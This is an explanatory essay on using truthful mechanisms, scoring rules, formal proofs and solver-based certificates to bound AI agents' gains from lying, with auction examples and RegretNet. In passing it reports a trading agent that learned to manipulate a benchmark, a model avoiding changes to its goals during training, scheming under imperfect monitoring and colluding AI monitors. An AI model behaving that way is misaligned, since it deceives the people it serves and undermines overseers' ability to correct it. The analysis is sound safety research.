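The overseer could multiply the score by 100, so that the agent loses 1 point by telling this lie. A designer could also count the skipped review as part of the mechanism's outcome and recalculate the gain from lying. Both approaches require estimating how much the agent values avoiding review, which may be very hard when the agent is an AI system.

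A report can also be worthless without being a deliberate lie. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) considers agents that may be lazy as well as dishonest. A lazy agent submits a report without making the observation it is supposed to describe. An overseer who wants evidence therefore has to give agents a reason to make the observation as well as to report it truthfully.

### Training without a reward for lying

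Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which makes them more likely to repeat actions that earned more reward. If lying earns more reward than telling the truth, the agent learns to lie. Hammond and colleagues describe a trading agent, trained to maximise profit, that learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, misleading other traders about market conditions. A truthful mechanism removes this incentive because lying never earns more than telling the truth.

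But training in a truthful mechanism may put little pressure on the agent to be truthful. Against any one rival in a second-price auction, many false bids earn as much as a truthful one. A false bid earns less only on average over many rivals, and the difference is small. If rivals' bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1, bidding 0.1 too high or too low reduces the agent's average earnings by 0.1²/2, or 0.005. Training could easily stop before the agent learned to bid its value. A developer can increase the pressure by choosing rivals whose bids often fall close to the agent's value.

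A more basic difficulty, which UK AISI lists among its open problems, is that economic models usually treat a participant's utility as fixed, whereas training can change an AI model's utility in response to what the model does. A model that knows it is in training may choose its actions to avoid being changed. Its gain from lying then includes the value it places on keeping its current goals, which an auction's payment rule does not account for.

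### The argument in six premises

A certificate shows that, under stated assumptions, no participant can gain more than ε by lying. Concluding from this that lying will do little damage in practice requires six premises.

1. The bound holds for the rules that actually run. An operator might certify an exact VCG auction and then switch to a faster approximate version.
2. The types and utilities in the model are the participants' real ones. The designer may not know them, which is why Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, start from agents whose preferences and capabilities are both unknown.
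3. The mechanism can tie rewards to the truth. When agents report facts or forecasts, nobody may be able to check them.
4. The agents respond to the incentives. A language model may not work out from a description of the rules that the truth is its best option, and in a school-matching test in *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) a plain explanation that rejections were safe cut the average error from 4.2 to 0.2 percent.
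5. Agents deviate alone and in one game. Copies of one model might coordinate their reports, and a lie that costs an agent something today might pay off in later dealings.
6. Little to gain means little harm. In a second-price auction, a bidder with a value of 0.2 who knows that its rival has bid 0.9 can bid 0.89, which costs the rival 0.69 and the liar nothing.

Mathematics can largely settle whether a bound holds for a given set of rules. Whether an agent has the modelled utilities and responds to incentives is an empirical question, and the answer may change each time a developer updates the model. The link between gain and harm is weaker still. ε measures only what the liar gains, so a correct certificate could leave the rival in the last example unprotected.

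The safety argument needs fewer premises for some mechanisms than for others. An auctioneer, for example, does not have to check bidders' stated values, because a bidder who misstates its value can win an item at too high a price or lose one it would have gained from buying. An overseer who asks an agent whether its code is safe cannot rely on a similar built-in penalty for a false answer.

### Honest agents, aligned agents and good objectives

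An honest agent tells the truth even when lying would benefit it. The person who bid her full value in the first-price auction was honest, although her bid left her no profit. Even a completely dishonest agent will bid truthfully in a second-price auction, because doing so serves its interests. Its bids there are weak evidence of how it would behave under other rules.

An aligned agent does what its user wants, and the user may want it to misreport. For example, an agent that bids half its user's value in a first-price auction serves that user well. Aligning each agent with its user also does not ensure a good result for all the users. Hammond and colleagues argue that capable, aligned agents can produce disastrous outcomes together even if their objectives are arbitrarily similar.

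Truthful rules can also serve a bad objective. Suppose two airlines' agents compete in a second-price auction for a night landing slot, worth $100,000 to one airline and $70,000 to the other. The noise would cost nearby residents $150,000. Both agents bid truthfully and the slot goes to the airline that values it more, which is efficient for the bidders but leaves people $50,000 worse off overall, including the residents. A VCG mechanism that also took the residents' reports would leave the slot unused, but the proof that the original auction is truthful doesn't depend on including them.

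*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* considers whether the cheapest or best mechanism might encourage dishonesty, and answers that, by the revelation principle, a truthful mechanism can match it. The choice between two mechanisms can still matter for safety even when they have the same equilibrium result. An overseer can read the bidders' values directly from their reports in the half-price auction described earlier, but not from the bids in the first-price auction that it reproduces.

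### Who proposes incentives as a safety tool, and who doubts it

Training gives an agent goals that may not suit every setting in which people use it. In *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) make a general proposal to leave those goals alone and change the rules so that an agent pursuing them produces what people want. In their example, two agents each want as much cake as possible and the user wants an equal division. If one agent cuts and the other chooses first, the cutter does best by cutting equal pieces.

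The example works because both agents value every part of the cake alike. Suppose instead that half the cake is chocolate and half vanilla, that the cutter likes both equally, and that the chooser wants only chocolate. A cutter who knows this can put 51 percent of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. The chooser takes the first piece, and the cutter gets about three quarters of the cake by its own valuation, so the rule rewards strategy under these preferences.

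For harder cases, Zhang and colleagues propose searching by computer for rules that score well on a social goal, with a penalty for each participant's gain from lying. The resulting rules would be approximately truthful at best. They also concede that the usual assumptions of rationality and utility maximisation may not fit AI agents.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, are more confident on this point. They study systems in which a person or agent delegates tasks to AI agents that know things the delegator cannot easily observe. They argue that scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of conflicting goals, is a rational response to imperfect monitoring. An agent may hide what it does after receiving a task, or misrepresent what kind of agent it is to win trust and exploit it later. They answer the objection that language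 models may not be rational by arguing that developers train them to optimise objective functions, so the assumption of rationality suits them better than it suits people.

That reply assumes too readily that an agent ends up with the objective used in training. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents ignored it and still ran skilfully to the end of the level. A designer who had set incentives on the assumption that these agents wanted coins would have misjudged them.

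Pierucci and colleagues conclude that safety should rely less on agents' dispositions and more on the rules agents operate under. They propose a public set of rules, with monitors that detect violations and a system that imposes sanctions such as suspension. They aim to make compliance "incentive-compatible rather than disposition-dependent". In their model, breaking a rule never leaves an agent better off if the sanction exceeds the largest possible gain.

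The calculation treats detection as certain. If the monitors catch only one violation in five, deterring a violation that gains 10 requires a sanction of more than 50. The monitors may be AI systems too, and Hammond and colleagues warn that safety schemes in which AI systems check one another break down if those systems collude. They are more hopeful about the revelation principle. The computing power it needs has limited its practical use so far, but they think more capable agents might overcome that limit.

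UK AISI hopes that incentive-based methods will keep working as AI systems become more capable, and it has funded the work of Bergemann and colleagues. In its agenda, UK AISI also identifies a gap in the existing theory. A 2015 result shows that when an employer does not know what actions a worker could take, the best contract pays the worker a fixed share of the output. The proof assumes that no available action, such as sabotage, could severely harm the employer. UK AISI does not want to assume this about AI agents, and asks what the best mechanism would be if a less useful system were also less likely to cause such harm.

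## Why a small gain from lying can still allow a large lie

In a second-price auction, a losing bidder who knows the winning bid can raise the price at no cost to itself. If the two bidders' values are 0.9 and 0.5, the loser can bid 0.89, overstating its value by 0.39. This raises the price from 0.5 to 0.89 and cuts the winner's profit from 0.4 to 0.01, even though the auction is strategyproof and ε is therefore 0 on every measure.

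A bound of ε limits only the liar's gain, not how far the report is from the truth or how much others lose. The sixth premise of the safety argument, that lies do little harm when agents gain little from them, therefore needs further support. Either agents must have some reason to avoid lies that don't lower their own payoff, or the mechanism must make large lies lower the liar's payoff.

Uncertainty about the rival's bid creates some of that cost. The second bidder lost nothing by lying only because it knew the winning bid. If it knows only that the rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a bid of 0.89 may win the item at a price above 0.5, which is more than the item is worth to it. The expected loss is 0.39²/2, or about 0.076.

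When ε is positive, an agent may also lie just for the small gain. Conitzer, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss*, point out that an agent that uses a mechanism repeatedly may find a lie that reliably raises its profit. Software that gains a cent per trade by lying would make an extra $10,000 over a million trades.

### When every report is nearly optimal

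Differentially private mechanisms, which add noise so that no single report changes the odds of any outcome by much, are approximately truthful. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, object that a lie can neither raise nor lower a participant's expected payoff by more than 2ε. An agent that ignores differences of that size has no reason to prefer the truth to any other report.

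Their example is a seller of digital goods who can charge 0.5 or 1. Suppose each of 1,000 buyers values the product at 0.75 or 1.25, and the seller draws the price by the same random rule as the software seller described earlier, again with ε at 0.1. Reporting 0.75 always makes the lower price more likely, and every buyer prefers the lower price. Reporting 0.75 is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others report.

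If all 1,000 buyers have the high value and report it truthfully, the seller almost certainly charges 1 and earns 1,000. The first buyer to lie gains less than a trillionth. Even with the most favourable mix of reports, one buyer gains only about 0.006 by lying. But if all 1,000 buyers lie, the seller almost certainly charges 0.5 and earns 500.

Nissim and colleagues fix the mechanism with a lottery. With probability 1 − *q*, the seller uses the noisy rule. With probability *q*, the seller draws a price at random, without using the reports, and each buyer must buy if its reported value is above that price and can't buy if it is below. At a price of 1, a buyer who falsely reported 0.75 can't buy and misses a profit of 0.25. A buyer who falsely reported 1.25 has to buy and loses 0.25. If the two prices are equally likely, either lie costs the buyer 0.125 on average when the price is drawn at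 random.

A truthful report is best as long as *q* times that cost is at least 2ε. For ε = 0.01, *q* must be at least 0.16. Doubling *q* to 0.32 guarantees that any lie costs at least 0.02 overall. A smaller ε allows a smaller *q* but makes the noisy rule less accurate unless there are more buyers. With the best balance between the two, the result falls short of the optimum by order √(ln *n*/*n*) per participant.

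The repair works for any approximately strategyproof mechanism, not just private ones, but it has other requirements:

- No single participant may have much effect on the designer's objective. Revenue from selling one item fails this test, because a single buyer can raise the highest possible revenue from 0 to 1.
- For any two types there must be some outcome to which they would respond differently. Otherwise, holding a participant to its report can't penalise the lie.
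- The number of possible outcomes must not grow too fast with the number of participants, which rules out many matching problems.

Pai and Roth describe a simpler repair that makes reports binding in the noisy mechanism itself. Anyone whose reported value is at least the price must buy, so a buyer who exaggerates may have to pay more than the product is worth to it. If buyers also can't buy when the price is above their reported value, truth is the best report in the example above. However, the penalty for lying may be tiny. When the price is almost certain to be 0.5, a buyer who falsely claims the low value almost never misses a purchase. The lottery avoids this problem because its random price doesn't depend on what other buyers report.

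Making reports binding without adding noise can fail altogether. Nissim and colleagues consider *n* buyers who each value a product at either 1/*n* or a little over 1, and a seller who charges 1 if anyone reports the high value and 1/*n* otherwise. With 100 buyers who all value the product at 1.25, each makes a profit of 1.24 if everyone claims the low value. A buyer who tells the truth raises the price to 1 and makes only 0.25. It is therefore an equilibrium for everyone to lie, and the seller then collects a hundredth of the possible revenue.

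### Stakes outside the mechanism

A certificate covers only the utility in the designer's model. If an agent can also gain *b* elsewhere from a false report or the outcome it produces, its total gain from lying can be as large as ε + *b*. With a bound of 0.01 and an outside stake of 5, an agent could gain up to 5.01. In a differentially private mechanism, no lie lowers an agent's modeled utility by more than 2ε, so any outside benefit above 2ε makes lying worthwhile. Lowering ε in such a mechanism reduces what an agent can gain inside it, but also reduces what the agent can lose there by lying for outside reasons.

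Suppose the company behind the losing bidder in the opening auction owns a tenth of the seller. If the bidder raises the price by 0.39, the company earns 0.039 at no cost.

Chen, Chong and colleagues (2012), in *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy*, study another outside stake, the wish to keep one's type secret. They note that even an exactly truthful mechanism gives participants only a weak preference for the truth, which a concern for privacy could outweigh. They therefore add a second term to each participant's utility to account for what the outcome reveals about that participant.

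One mechanism holds an election between two candidates, adds noise to the vote count and announces only the winner. For any given draw of the noise, if a false vote would not change the winner, the voter gains nothing by lying, even counting privacy. If it would change the winner, the voter's preferred candidate loses, and with enough noise that harm to the voter outweighs any gain in privacy. More noise makes each vote less likely to change the winner, but it reduces the expected loss of privacy even faster.

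This solution works because the privacy cost depends on the announced result. If someone can see an agent's vote and pay for it, the agent profits from a false vote even when the winner stays the same.

An agent may also care about the other participants' profits, including out of spite. *Approaching Utopia* (Fiat, Karlin and colleagues, 2012) models this by adding a weighted sum of the others' profits to each participant's own, with negative weights for spite. In a second-price auction, a losing bidder with even the slightest spite may reduce the winner's profit to zero. The paper cites an experiment by David Cooper and Hanming Fang in which large overbids were more common when bidders thought their opponents had much higher values, which is consistent with spite.

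How much a spiteful bidder exaggerates depends on what it knows about its rival's bid. Suppose it values the item at 0.5 and would give up *s* dollars to cost its rival one dollar. If it knows that the rival has bid 0.9, it will bid just under 0.9 however small *s* is. If it knows only that the rival's bid is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, overbidding by *d* costs it *d*²/2 on average and costs the rival *d*/2 − *d*²/2. The best overbid is then 0.5*s*/(1 + *s*), which is about 0.005 for *s* = 0.01. An agent trained to maximise its lead over a rival has *s* = 1, so it overbids by 0.25 even without knowing the rival's bid.

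Fiat and colleagues give two reasons for not treating spite as part of each participant's type and running VCG on the result. VCG assumes that participants don't care about one another's payments, but spiteful participants do. The mechanism would also maximise a total that includes one participant's pleasure in another's loss.

### Making larger lies cost more

Under a strict incentive, every lie lowers the agent's payoff from the mechanism. The most useful strict incentives lower it more for larger lies, which limits how far an agent with a given stake outside the mechanism will depart from the truth.

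Fiat and colleagues call a mechanism *c*-strongly truthful if a participant with value *v* that reports *r* loses at least *c*(*r* − *v*)²/2 compared with reporting the truth. For one buyer with a value between 0 and 1, the seller can draw a price uniformly from that range and sell whenever the report is at least the price. A buyer that reports *r* wins with probability *r* and pays *r*²/2 on average, so its expected gain is *vr* − *r*²/2. This is (*v* − *r*)²/2 less than it would get by reporting truthfully, so the mechanism is 1-strongly truthful.

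No other way of selling the item to this buyer does better. A mechanism can penalise lies everywhere only if the probability of a sale keeps rising with the report. That probability can rise only from 0 to 1, so the penalty weakens as the range of possible values widens. If the value could be anything from $0 to $10,000, *c* is at most 1/10,000, and a lie of $100 may cost the buyer as little as 50 cents.

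**Forecasts.** A proper scoring rule does the same for beliefs. The earlier example of an agent reporting on its own code used the quadratic rule, which pays a forecaster 1 − (*x* − *q*)² for stating a probability *q*, where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Fiat and colleagues show that their random-price sale is this rule in another form. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is *p*.

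- If it reports *q*, its expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to *p* − 2*pq* + *q*².
- If it reports *p*, its expected penalty is *p* − *p*².
- The difference is *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*², or (*p* − *q*)².

The error in an agent's report is the square root of the score it loses by misreporting, so an agent that ignores losses below 0.01 can be off by at most 0.1. Reducing the largest error tenfold requires multiplying the score by 100. If the score is multiplied by *k* and the agent has at most *b* points at stake elsewhere, the error is at most √(*b*/*k*). When *b* is 5, keeping the error within 0.01 requires a *k* of at least 50,000.

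Larger scores limit lies but don't always eliminate them. If an agent gains *a* for each unit by which it raises its forecast, it does best to exaggerate by *a*/(2*k*), as long as this doesn't push the forecast above 1. A very small lie barely lowers the agent's expected score, so even a weak outside incentive leads it to distort its forecast somewhat. The rule also works only if someone eventually observes whether the event happened.

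Occasionally using a mechanism with strict incentives can also protect one that lacks them. Fiat and colleagues ask participants for their values, then usually run VCG but occasionally pick one participant and use the random-price sale instead. Suppose there are ten bidders with values between 0 and 1, and the sale replaces VCG a tenth of the time. Their theorem guarantees each bidder at least 90 percent of its profit under truthful VCG, minus 0.1, as long as no bidder would give up more than about $1.50 to cost a rival $1 million. The amount of spite the mechanism can tolerate falls with the cube of the number of bidders. Fiat and colleagues acknowledge that this amount is extremely small and leave open whether another mechanism could tolerate more.

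The penalties needed to prevent small lies can be enormous. In *Mechanism Design and Strong Truthfulness*, Giannakopoulos considers computers that report how long each of several tasks would take them. A scheduler usually assigns the tasks to finish the whole job as early as possible, but sometimes tests the computers with a strongly truthful rule. Suppose two computers share ten tasks, each task takes one to two hours, and the scheduler runs the test a tenth of the time. A computer might avoid up to 20 hours of work by lying. To deter lies of more than a minute and a half about any task, the scheduler would have to multiply the stakes of the test by 640,000.

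### Converting approximate truthfulness into exact truthfulness

Designers can also try to remove the gain from lying. Conitzer and colleagues give a procedure that makes an approximately truthful mechanism exactly Bayesian incentive compatible. For a single participant whose types are equally likely, the procedure draws an arrow from each type to every other type whose outcome and payment it likes at least as much as its own. It then repeats two steps:

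1. If the arrows form a loop and at least one type on it would gain by lying, each type on the loop receives the outcome and payment of the next. Nobody is worse off, and the seller's revenue is unchanged.
2. If no such loop remains, the procedure picks a type that would gain by lying but that no other type strictly prefers to imitate. It lowers that type's payment, along with the payments of any types that would otherwise start to envy it.

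The total value of the outcomes never falls. The expected loss of revenue is at most ε times the number of possible types, summed over all participants, which can be far more than ε. In an example adapted from the paper, a seller offers 100 products and faces a buyer of one of 100 equally likely types. Type 1 values product 1 at $1. Every other type *j* values product *j* at $*j*, product *j* − 1 at one cent less than that, and the rest at nothing. The seller charges $*j* for product *j*.

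A buyer of type 60 pays $60 if truthful, but could gain 99 cents by claiming to be type 59. To prevent this while still giving all buyers their favourite product, the seller can charge only a cent more for each product than for the one before. Since type 1 will pay no more than $1, the prices must run from $1 to $1.99. Removing the 99-cent gain therefore lowers average revenue from $50.50 to about $1.50.

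Most of that cost comes from requiring that no buyer lose even a cent of value. If the seller withdrew the even-numbered products, half the buyers would take their second choice, average revenue would be $50, and truthful reporting would be optimal for every type of buyer.

Older methods for converting an approximately incentive-compatible mechanism into an exactly incentive-compatible one draw sample types for each participant. An internal VCG auction matches the participant's reported type to one of these samples, which replaces the report in the original mechanism. The revenue guarantee allows a loss of up to a fraction √ε of the total, plus an amount of order *n*√ε for *n* participants. At ε = 0.01, the fraction is 10 percent. These methods could also take impractically long to run. *An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction* (Cai, Oikonomou and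 Velegkas, 2019) gives two faster versions with negligible revenue loss. One needs only samples of participants' types but restricts the possible outcomes, while the other allows any outcomes but needs the full distribution of types.

The conversion also depends on how the designer measured ε. Conitzer and colleagues prove that if ε is an average over all types and some types are more common than others, it may be impossible to preserve total value with only a negligible loss of revenue. A type that appears once in a thousand cases might gain $10 by lying, which adds only a cent to the average. If the seller cuts that type's price by $10, a much more common type may imitate it, and the seller has to cut the common type's price too.

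Even a successful conversion ensures only that an agent can't gain by lying, not that it would lose anything by doing so. The auction at the start of this section was already exactly truthful, so a conversion would leave it unchanged.

### Limiting the damage directly

*Safe implementation* (Gavan and Penta, 2025) focuses on the harm a deviation can cause instead of the deviator's gain. For each possible state of the world, the designer specifies the outcomes it wants and a wider set it would accept. A mechanism is safe at level *k* if its equilibria produce the wanted outcomes and the result stays acceptable when any *k* or fewer participants deviate for any reason, including mistakes, spite and calculated lies. If the designer of the opening auction accepted only prices within 0.1 of the second-highest value, the auction would fail even at level 1.

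The same requirement limits the punishments a designer can use. In one example, a regulator wants to open three firms' home markets to competition when demand is medium or high, and keep them closed when it is low. The firms know the level of demand, but the regulator doesn't. To stop the firms from passing off high demand as low, the regulator has to threaten to let one indebted firm go bankrupt. Bankruptcy is acceptable when demand is high but not when it is low. Since a single firm's deviation could trigger the bankruptcy even when demand is low, the regulator can't use the threat and has to keep the markets closed when demand is high as well.

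If the designer accepts only one ideal outcome in each state, only a rule that always chooses the same outcome is safe. But in a standard model with two private goods and at least three participants, Gavan and Penta show that almost any rule can be safe to within any chosen distance of the ideal outcome, however small, as long as fewer than half the participants deviate. An efficient rule for assigning a single item can also be safe if giving the item to nobody is always acceptable and, whoever should win, at least one other recipient is acceptable.

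Another modest requirement is that one deviation never leaves anybody with their least preferred outcome. No mechanism that aims at a single outcome in each state can guarantee this if participants may rank the outcomes in any order and there are at least as many participants as outcomes. This holds however the designer expects participants to behave.

The positive results also assume that every participant knows the true state of the world, including the others' preferences, and that only the designer doesn't. The mechanism can then check each participant's report against the others. It can't do this when each AI agent knows only its own user's preferences.

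## Certifying a mechanism whose rules are known

The safety argument's first premise is that the bound on the gain from lying holds for the rules that actually run. An inspector who can read the rules can check the bound mathematically, with a computer doing much of the work. Depending on the form of the rules, this can be easy or hard. The proof for a second-price auction takes only a few lines, but a neural network that sets prices is harder to check because it may contain thousands of numbers with no evident meaning.

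### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof is written in a language precise enough for a program, the proof checker, to confirm every step. Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues propose such proofs as certificates in *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design* (2016). Building the proof is hard, but the designer does it only once, and participants can then check it automatically without understanding it. Participants may need this reassurance. School officials in Denver and New Orleans told parents to rank schools in their true order of preference, but few of the parents researchers interviewed trusted the advice.

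The main example is a general method for turning any algorithm into a Bayesian incentive-compatible mechanism. It is one of the sampling methods that the previous section mentioned for removing a small gain from lying. The mechanism does the following for each participant separately:

1. It draws some imaginary participants from the known distribution of types and places the real participant's report among them at random.
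2. It draws an equal number of substitute types from the same distribution.
3. It calculates how much each participant, real or imaginary, would value the algorithm's outcome, on average, if it reported each substitute type.
4. It runs a VCG auction to match participants with substitutes.
5. It gives the algorithm the real participant's substitute in place of its report, and charges the VCG payment.

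VCG makes truthful reporting optimal in the matching, provided that the values from step 3 are correct. They are correct if the types that other participants send to the algorithm follow the original distribution. This condition holds because VCG uses every substitute exactly once and the real participant's position is random, so its substitute is also a random draw from that distribution.

Barthe and colleagues express truthfulness as a comparison between two runs of a program that computes one participant's utility. The participant's true type is the same in both runs, but the report equals that type in one run and can be anything in the other. The truthful run must give at least as much utility. Automatic solvers proved all but three of the facts this required. The researchers proved those three with interactive tools, including the fact that substitutes follow the original distribution.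 They also produced the first formal proof that VCG is truthful.

The checker accepts some basic facts as axioms, for example that raising every possible value of a quantity can't lower its average. The economic assumptions are more open to doubt. Types must be independent draws from a known distribution, and the other participants must report truthfully. The program must also compute the averages in step 3 exactly. An operator who estimated them from samples would be running a slightly different mechanism, which the proof doesn't cover.

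AI has since made formal proofs much cheaper to write. Two libraries of economic theory, both called EconCSLib, appeared in 2026. They are written in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. In one *EconCSLib* (Bei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), experts choose the definitions and AI tools help with the proofs. It has more than 1,300 theorems and lemmas, including results on second-price auctions, VCG and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. In the other *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026), a language model writes all the Lean code. By July 2026 this library covered 20 research papers in nearly a million lines. At standard prices, the computing for the first 13 papers and part of about five more would have cost roughly $16,000.

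Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement is the one its author intended. For example, bidders in a first-price auction can gain by bidding below their value but not by bidding above it. If the formal definition of lying accidentally covered only overbids, Lean would accept a correct proof that the auction is truthful.

Garg reports that translation errors are the most common problem. Sometimes the code assumes what it should prove. To catch such errors, one model translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original paper, and another compares the result with the original. The two models may miss the same errors, and people had checked few of the translations when Garg's paper appeared.

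Authors can help by listing what the computer did not check. *Computing Multi-Slot First-Price Pacing Equilibria at Scale via Entropic Smoothing* (2026), which concerns bidding in advertising auctions, has Lean proofs of all its main results, with two stated exceptions. One is the claim that a standard optimisation method converges, which the paper takes from earlier work.

Formal proofs are also useful when an argument is too long for people to check comfortably. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) concerns rules that combine several rankings into one. A readable version of part of its impossibility proof takes up more than 20 pages and applies the definition of strategyproofness over 3,000 times. The proof assistant Isabelle confirmed the result.

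### Designing rules that are easy to check

A designer who already has a proof of incentive compatibility can give it to participants. Checking an unfamiliar mechanism without a proof is much harder. Brânzei and Procaccia remark in *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (2014) that this is typically extremely hard and can even be undecidable, meaning that no program can always give the right answer. They don't prove this, but a simple construction supports it.

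Suppose a seller offers a buyer an item for $10. The buyer reports a whole-dollar value *n* and gets the item at that price if *n* is at least 10. The seller also runs some computer program for up to *n* steps and pays the buyer $20 if it stops by then.

If the program never stops, this is an ordinary fixed-price sale, and a buyer gains nothing by lying. If the program stops after *N* steps, a buyer who values the item at $0 can report *N* and come out at least $10 ahead, even if it has to buy the item. A method that could decide whether any given sale of this kind is truthful could therefore decide whether any given program eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can do that.

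Brânzei and Procaccia respond by restricting the form of the rules for placing a facility, such as the fire station in an earlier example, on a single road. Their mechanisms are decision trees in which each branching point compares two reported locations and each endpoint returns a weighted average of the reports.

To find a profitable lie, the algorithm checks every participant against every pair of endpoints. For each combination, it checks whether some set of true locations leads to one endpoint while a change in that participant's report leads to the other and brings the facility closer to them. All these conditions are linear, so a standard method can settle each case quickly. If no case has a solution, the mechanism is strategyproof for every possible set of locations.

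The tree for the median of three reports has six endpoints. The algorithm solves at most 432 small problems, with separate cases for which side of the participant the facility is on before and after a false report. A tree that returns the average fails the check. If the true locations are 0, 1 and 1, the average is 2/3, but the participant at 0 can move the facility to 0 by reporting −2.

The time this takes grows only moderately with the size of the tree, but the trees can be huge. For example, choosing the median minimises the total distance to the facility, but a tree that finds the median of many reports needs an impractical number of endpoints. With *n* participants, even the best truthful trees of manageable size can produce a total distance of order *n*/log *n* times the minimum.

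Randomisation removes most of this loss. A mechanism can pick a small random group of participants and use the median of their reports. Brânzei and Procaccia show that trees of manageable size can then come within any chosen percentage of the minimum on average. The mechanism stays strategyproof even for a participant who knows the result of the random draw in advance.

### How RegretNet learns an auction

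The choice between simple rules and good results is harder in auctions of several items. Economists know the revenue-maximising auction for one item, but have no general solution for even two items and two bidders. In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017), Dütting, Feng and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to act as auctions. Their system, RegretNet, uses one network to compute each bidder's chance of winning each item from the bids, and another to compute the payments.

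Training starts with random sets of bidder values. For each set, the system calculates the revenue from truthful bids and searches for a profitable lie by each bidder. It then adjusts the networks to raise revenue and reduce the gains from lying, and increases the penalty on those gains if they persist. Training aims to reduce the average ex post gain, which was 1/6 in the earlier first-price example.

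The search for lies uses gradient ascent. It starts with a false bid, calculates which small change would raise the bidder's utility fastest, makes that change and repeats. Dütting and colleagues used this search to train auctions with up to 5 bidders and 10 items, and found very small gains from lying. An older method that lists every combination of bids took 69 hours for 2 bidders and 3 items, even with only five possible values per item.

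Gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum, so the search may miss a lie that gains the bidder much more. The best lie it finds therefore gives only a lower bound on the most the bidder can gain by lying, whereas a certificate needs an upper bound.

The difference can be large. You, Zhuang and colleagues retested several learned auctions in *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (2026). They first searched for the best lie about each item separately, then started gradient ascent from those lies. The table shows their results for 3 bidders and 10 items, each worth between 0 and 1 to each bidder.

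| Learned auction | Average gain from original search | Average gain from new search | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 5.54 |
| ALGnet | 0.0016 | 0.0047 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 0.0052 | 0.3658 | 6.18 |

RegretNet's original test used 1,000 starting points for each search, while RegretFormer's used one. RegretFormer also appeared to earn the most revenue, but that figure assumes bidders tell the truth even though the auction rewards lying.

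For ALGnet, lies about just one item were worth 0.0022 on average, more than the original search had found over all possible lies, so that search must have missed more profitable lies. The new figures are still lower bounds, because they also come from a search.

### The integer-programming certificate

*Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) shows how to calculate the largest gain exactly. It adapts a method for testing whether small changes to an image can fool a neural network. The adapted method requires a network built from piecewise-linear parts, whose graphs consist of straight segments.

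The standard part is a unit that takes a number *z* and outputs *y* = max(0, *z*). If *z* always lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, four inequalities and a switch *d*, which must be 0 or 1, describe the unit exactly:

*y* ≥ 0,  *y* ≥ *z*,  *y* ≤ *ud*,  *y* ≤ *z* − *l*(1 − *d*).

These conditions force *y* to equal *z* when *d* is 1 and to equal 0 when *d* is 0. Writing them for every unit turns the network into an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

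RegretNet has some curved parts that don't fit this form. Curry and colleagues replaced the function that divides each item among the bidders with a piecewise-linear one, and did the same for part of the payment network. RegretNet also charges each bidder a fraction of the reported value of its winnings, so that no truthful bidder pays more than its winnings are worth. Calculating this charge multiplies variables together, which makes the program much harder to solve. The researchers either accepted the extra difficulty or dropped the guarantee and penalised overcharging during training.

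Certifying one bidder's gain from lying starts by fixing that bidder's true values and the other bidders' bids. A solver then maximises the bidder's utility over all the bids the bidder could make. It divides the possible settings of the switches into groups, calculates an upper bound on the utility in each group, and discards any group whose bound is below the best result so far. When no groups remain, the solver has proved that no bid does better than the best one it found. Subtracting the utility of the truthful bid from the utility of that best bid gives the exact gain from lying.

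The table gives the results for the first bidder in each auction. Items are worth between 0 and 1, so a bidder can gain at most 2. "Stable units" means that training encouraged each unit to stay either on or off for all bids, which leaves fewer on/off combinations for the solver to check.

| Auction | Network | Average gain, search | Average gain, certified | Ratio | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
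| 1 bidder, 2 items | Overcharging impossible | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.73 | 25.6 s |
| 1 bidder, 2 items | Overcharging impossible, stable units | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.70 | 7.2 s |
| 1 bidder, 2 items | Overcharging penalised, stable units | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.84 | 0.03 s |
| 2 bidders, 2 items | Overcharging impossible | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.64 | 13.9 s |
| 2 bidders, 2 items | Overcharging impossible, stable units | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.63 | 5.8 s |
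| 2 bidders, 2 items | Overcharging penalised, stable units | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.53 | 5.5 s |

The search therefore found between 53 and 84 percent of the true average gain. The two averages come from different random sets of values, 3,000 for the search and 1,000 for the certificates, but chance can't explain the gap. In the first auction with two bidders, the averages differ by 0.005, about nine times the standard error of the difference.

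Each certificate covers only one set of true values, so even a thousand certificates leave every other set unchecked. The average gain can also be much smaller than the largest. Curry and colleagues found a few sets of values where a bidder could gain about 0.1, several times the average. Lotan, Talgam-Cohen and Romano (2024) tested RegretNet with 2 bidders and 3 items in *Conformalized Strategy-Proof Auctions*, and the largest gain kept rising as they tried more auctions. Bounding the gain for untested values calls for statistical methods, which the next section covers.

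An operator also can't run this check on its actual bidders, because it sees their bids but not their values. If a bidder with a value of 0.9 bids 0.5, an operator that treats bids as values would certify how much a bidder with a value of 0.5 could gain.

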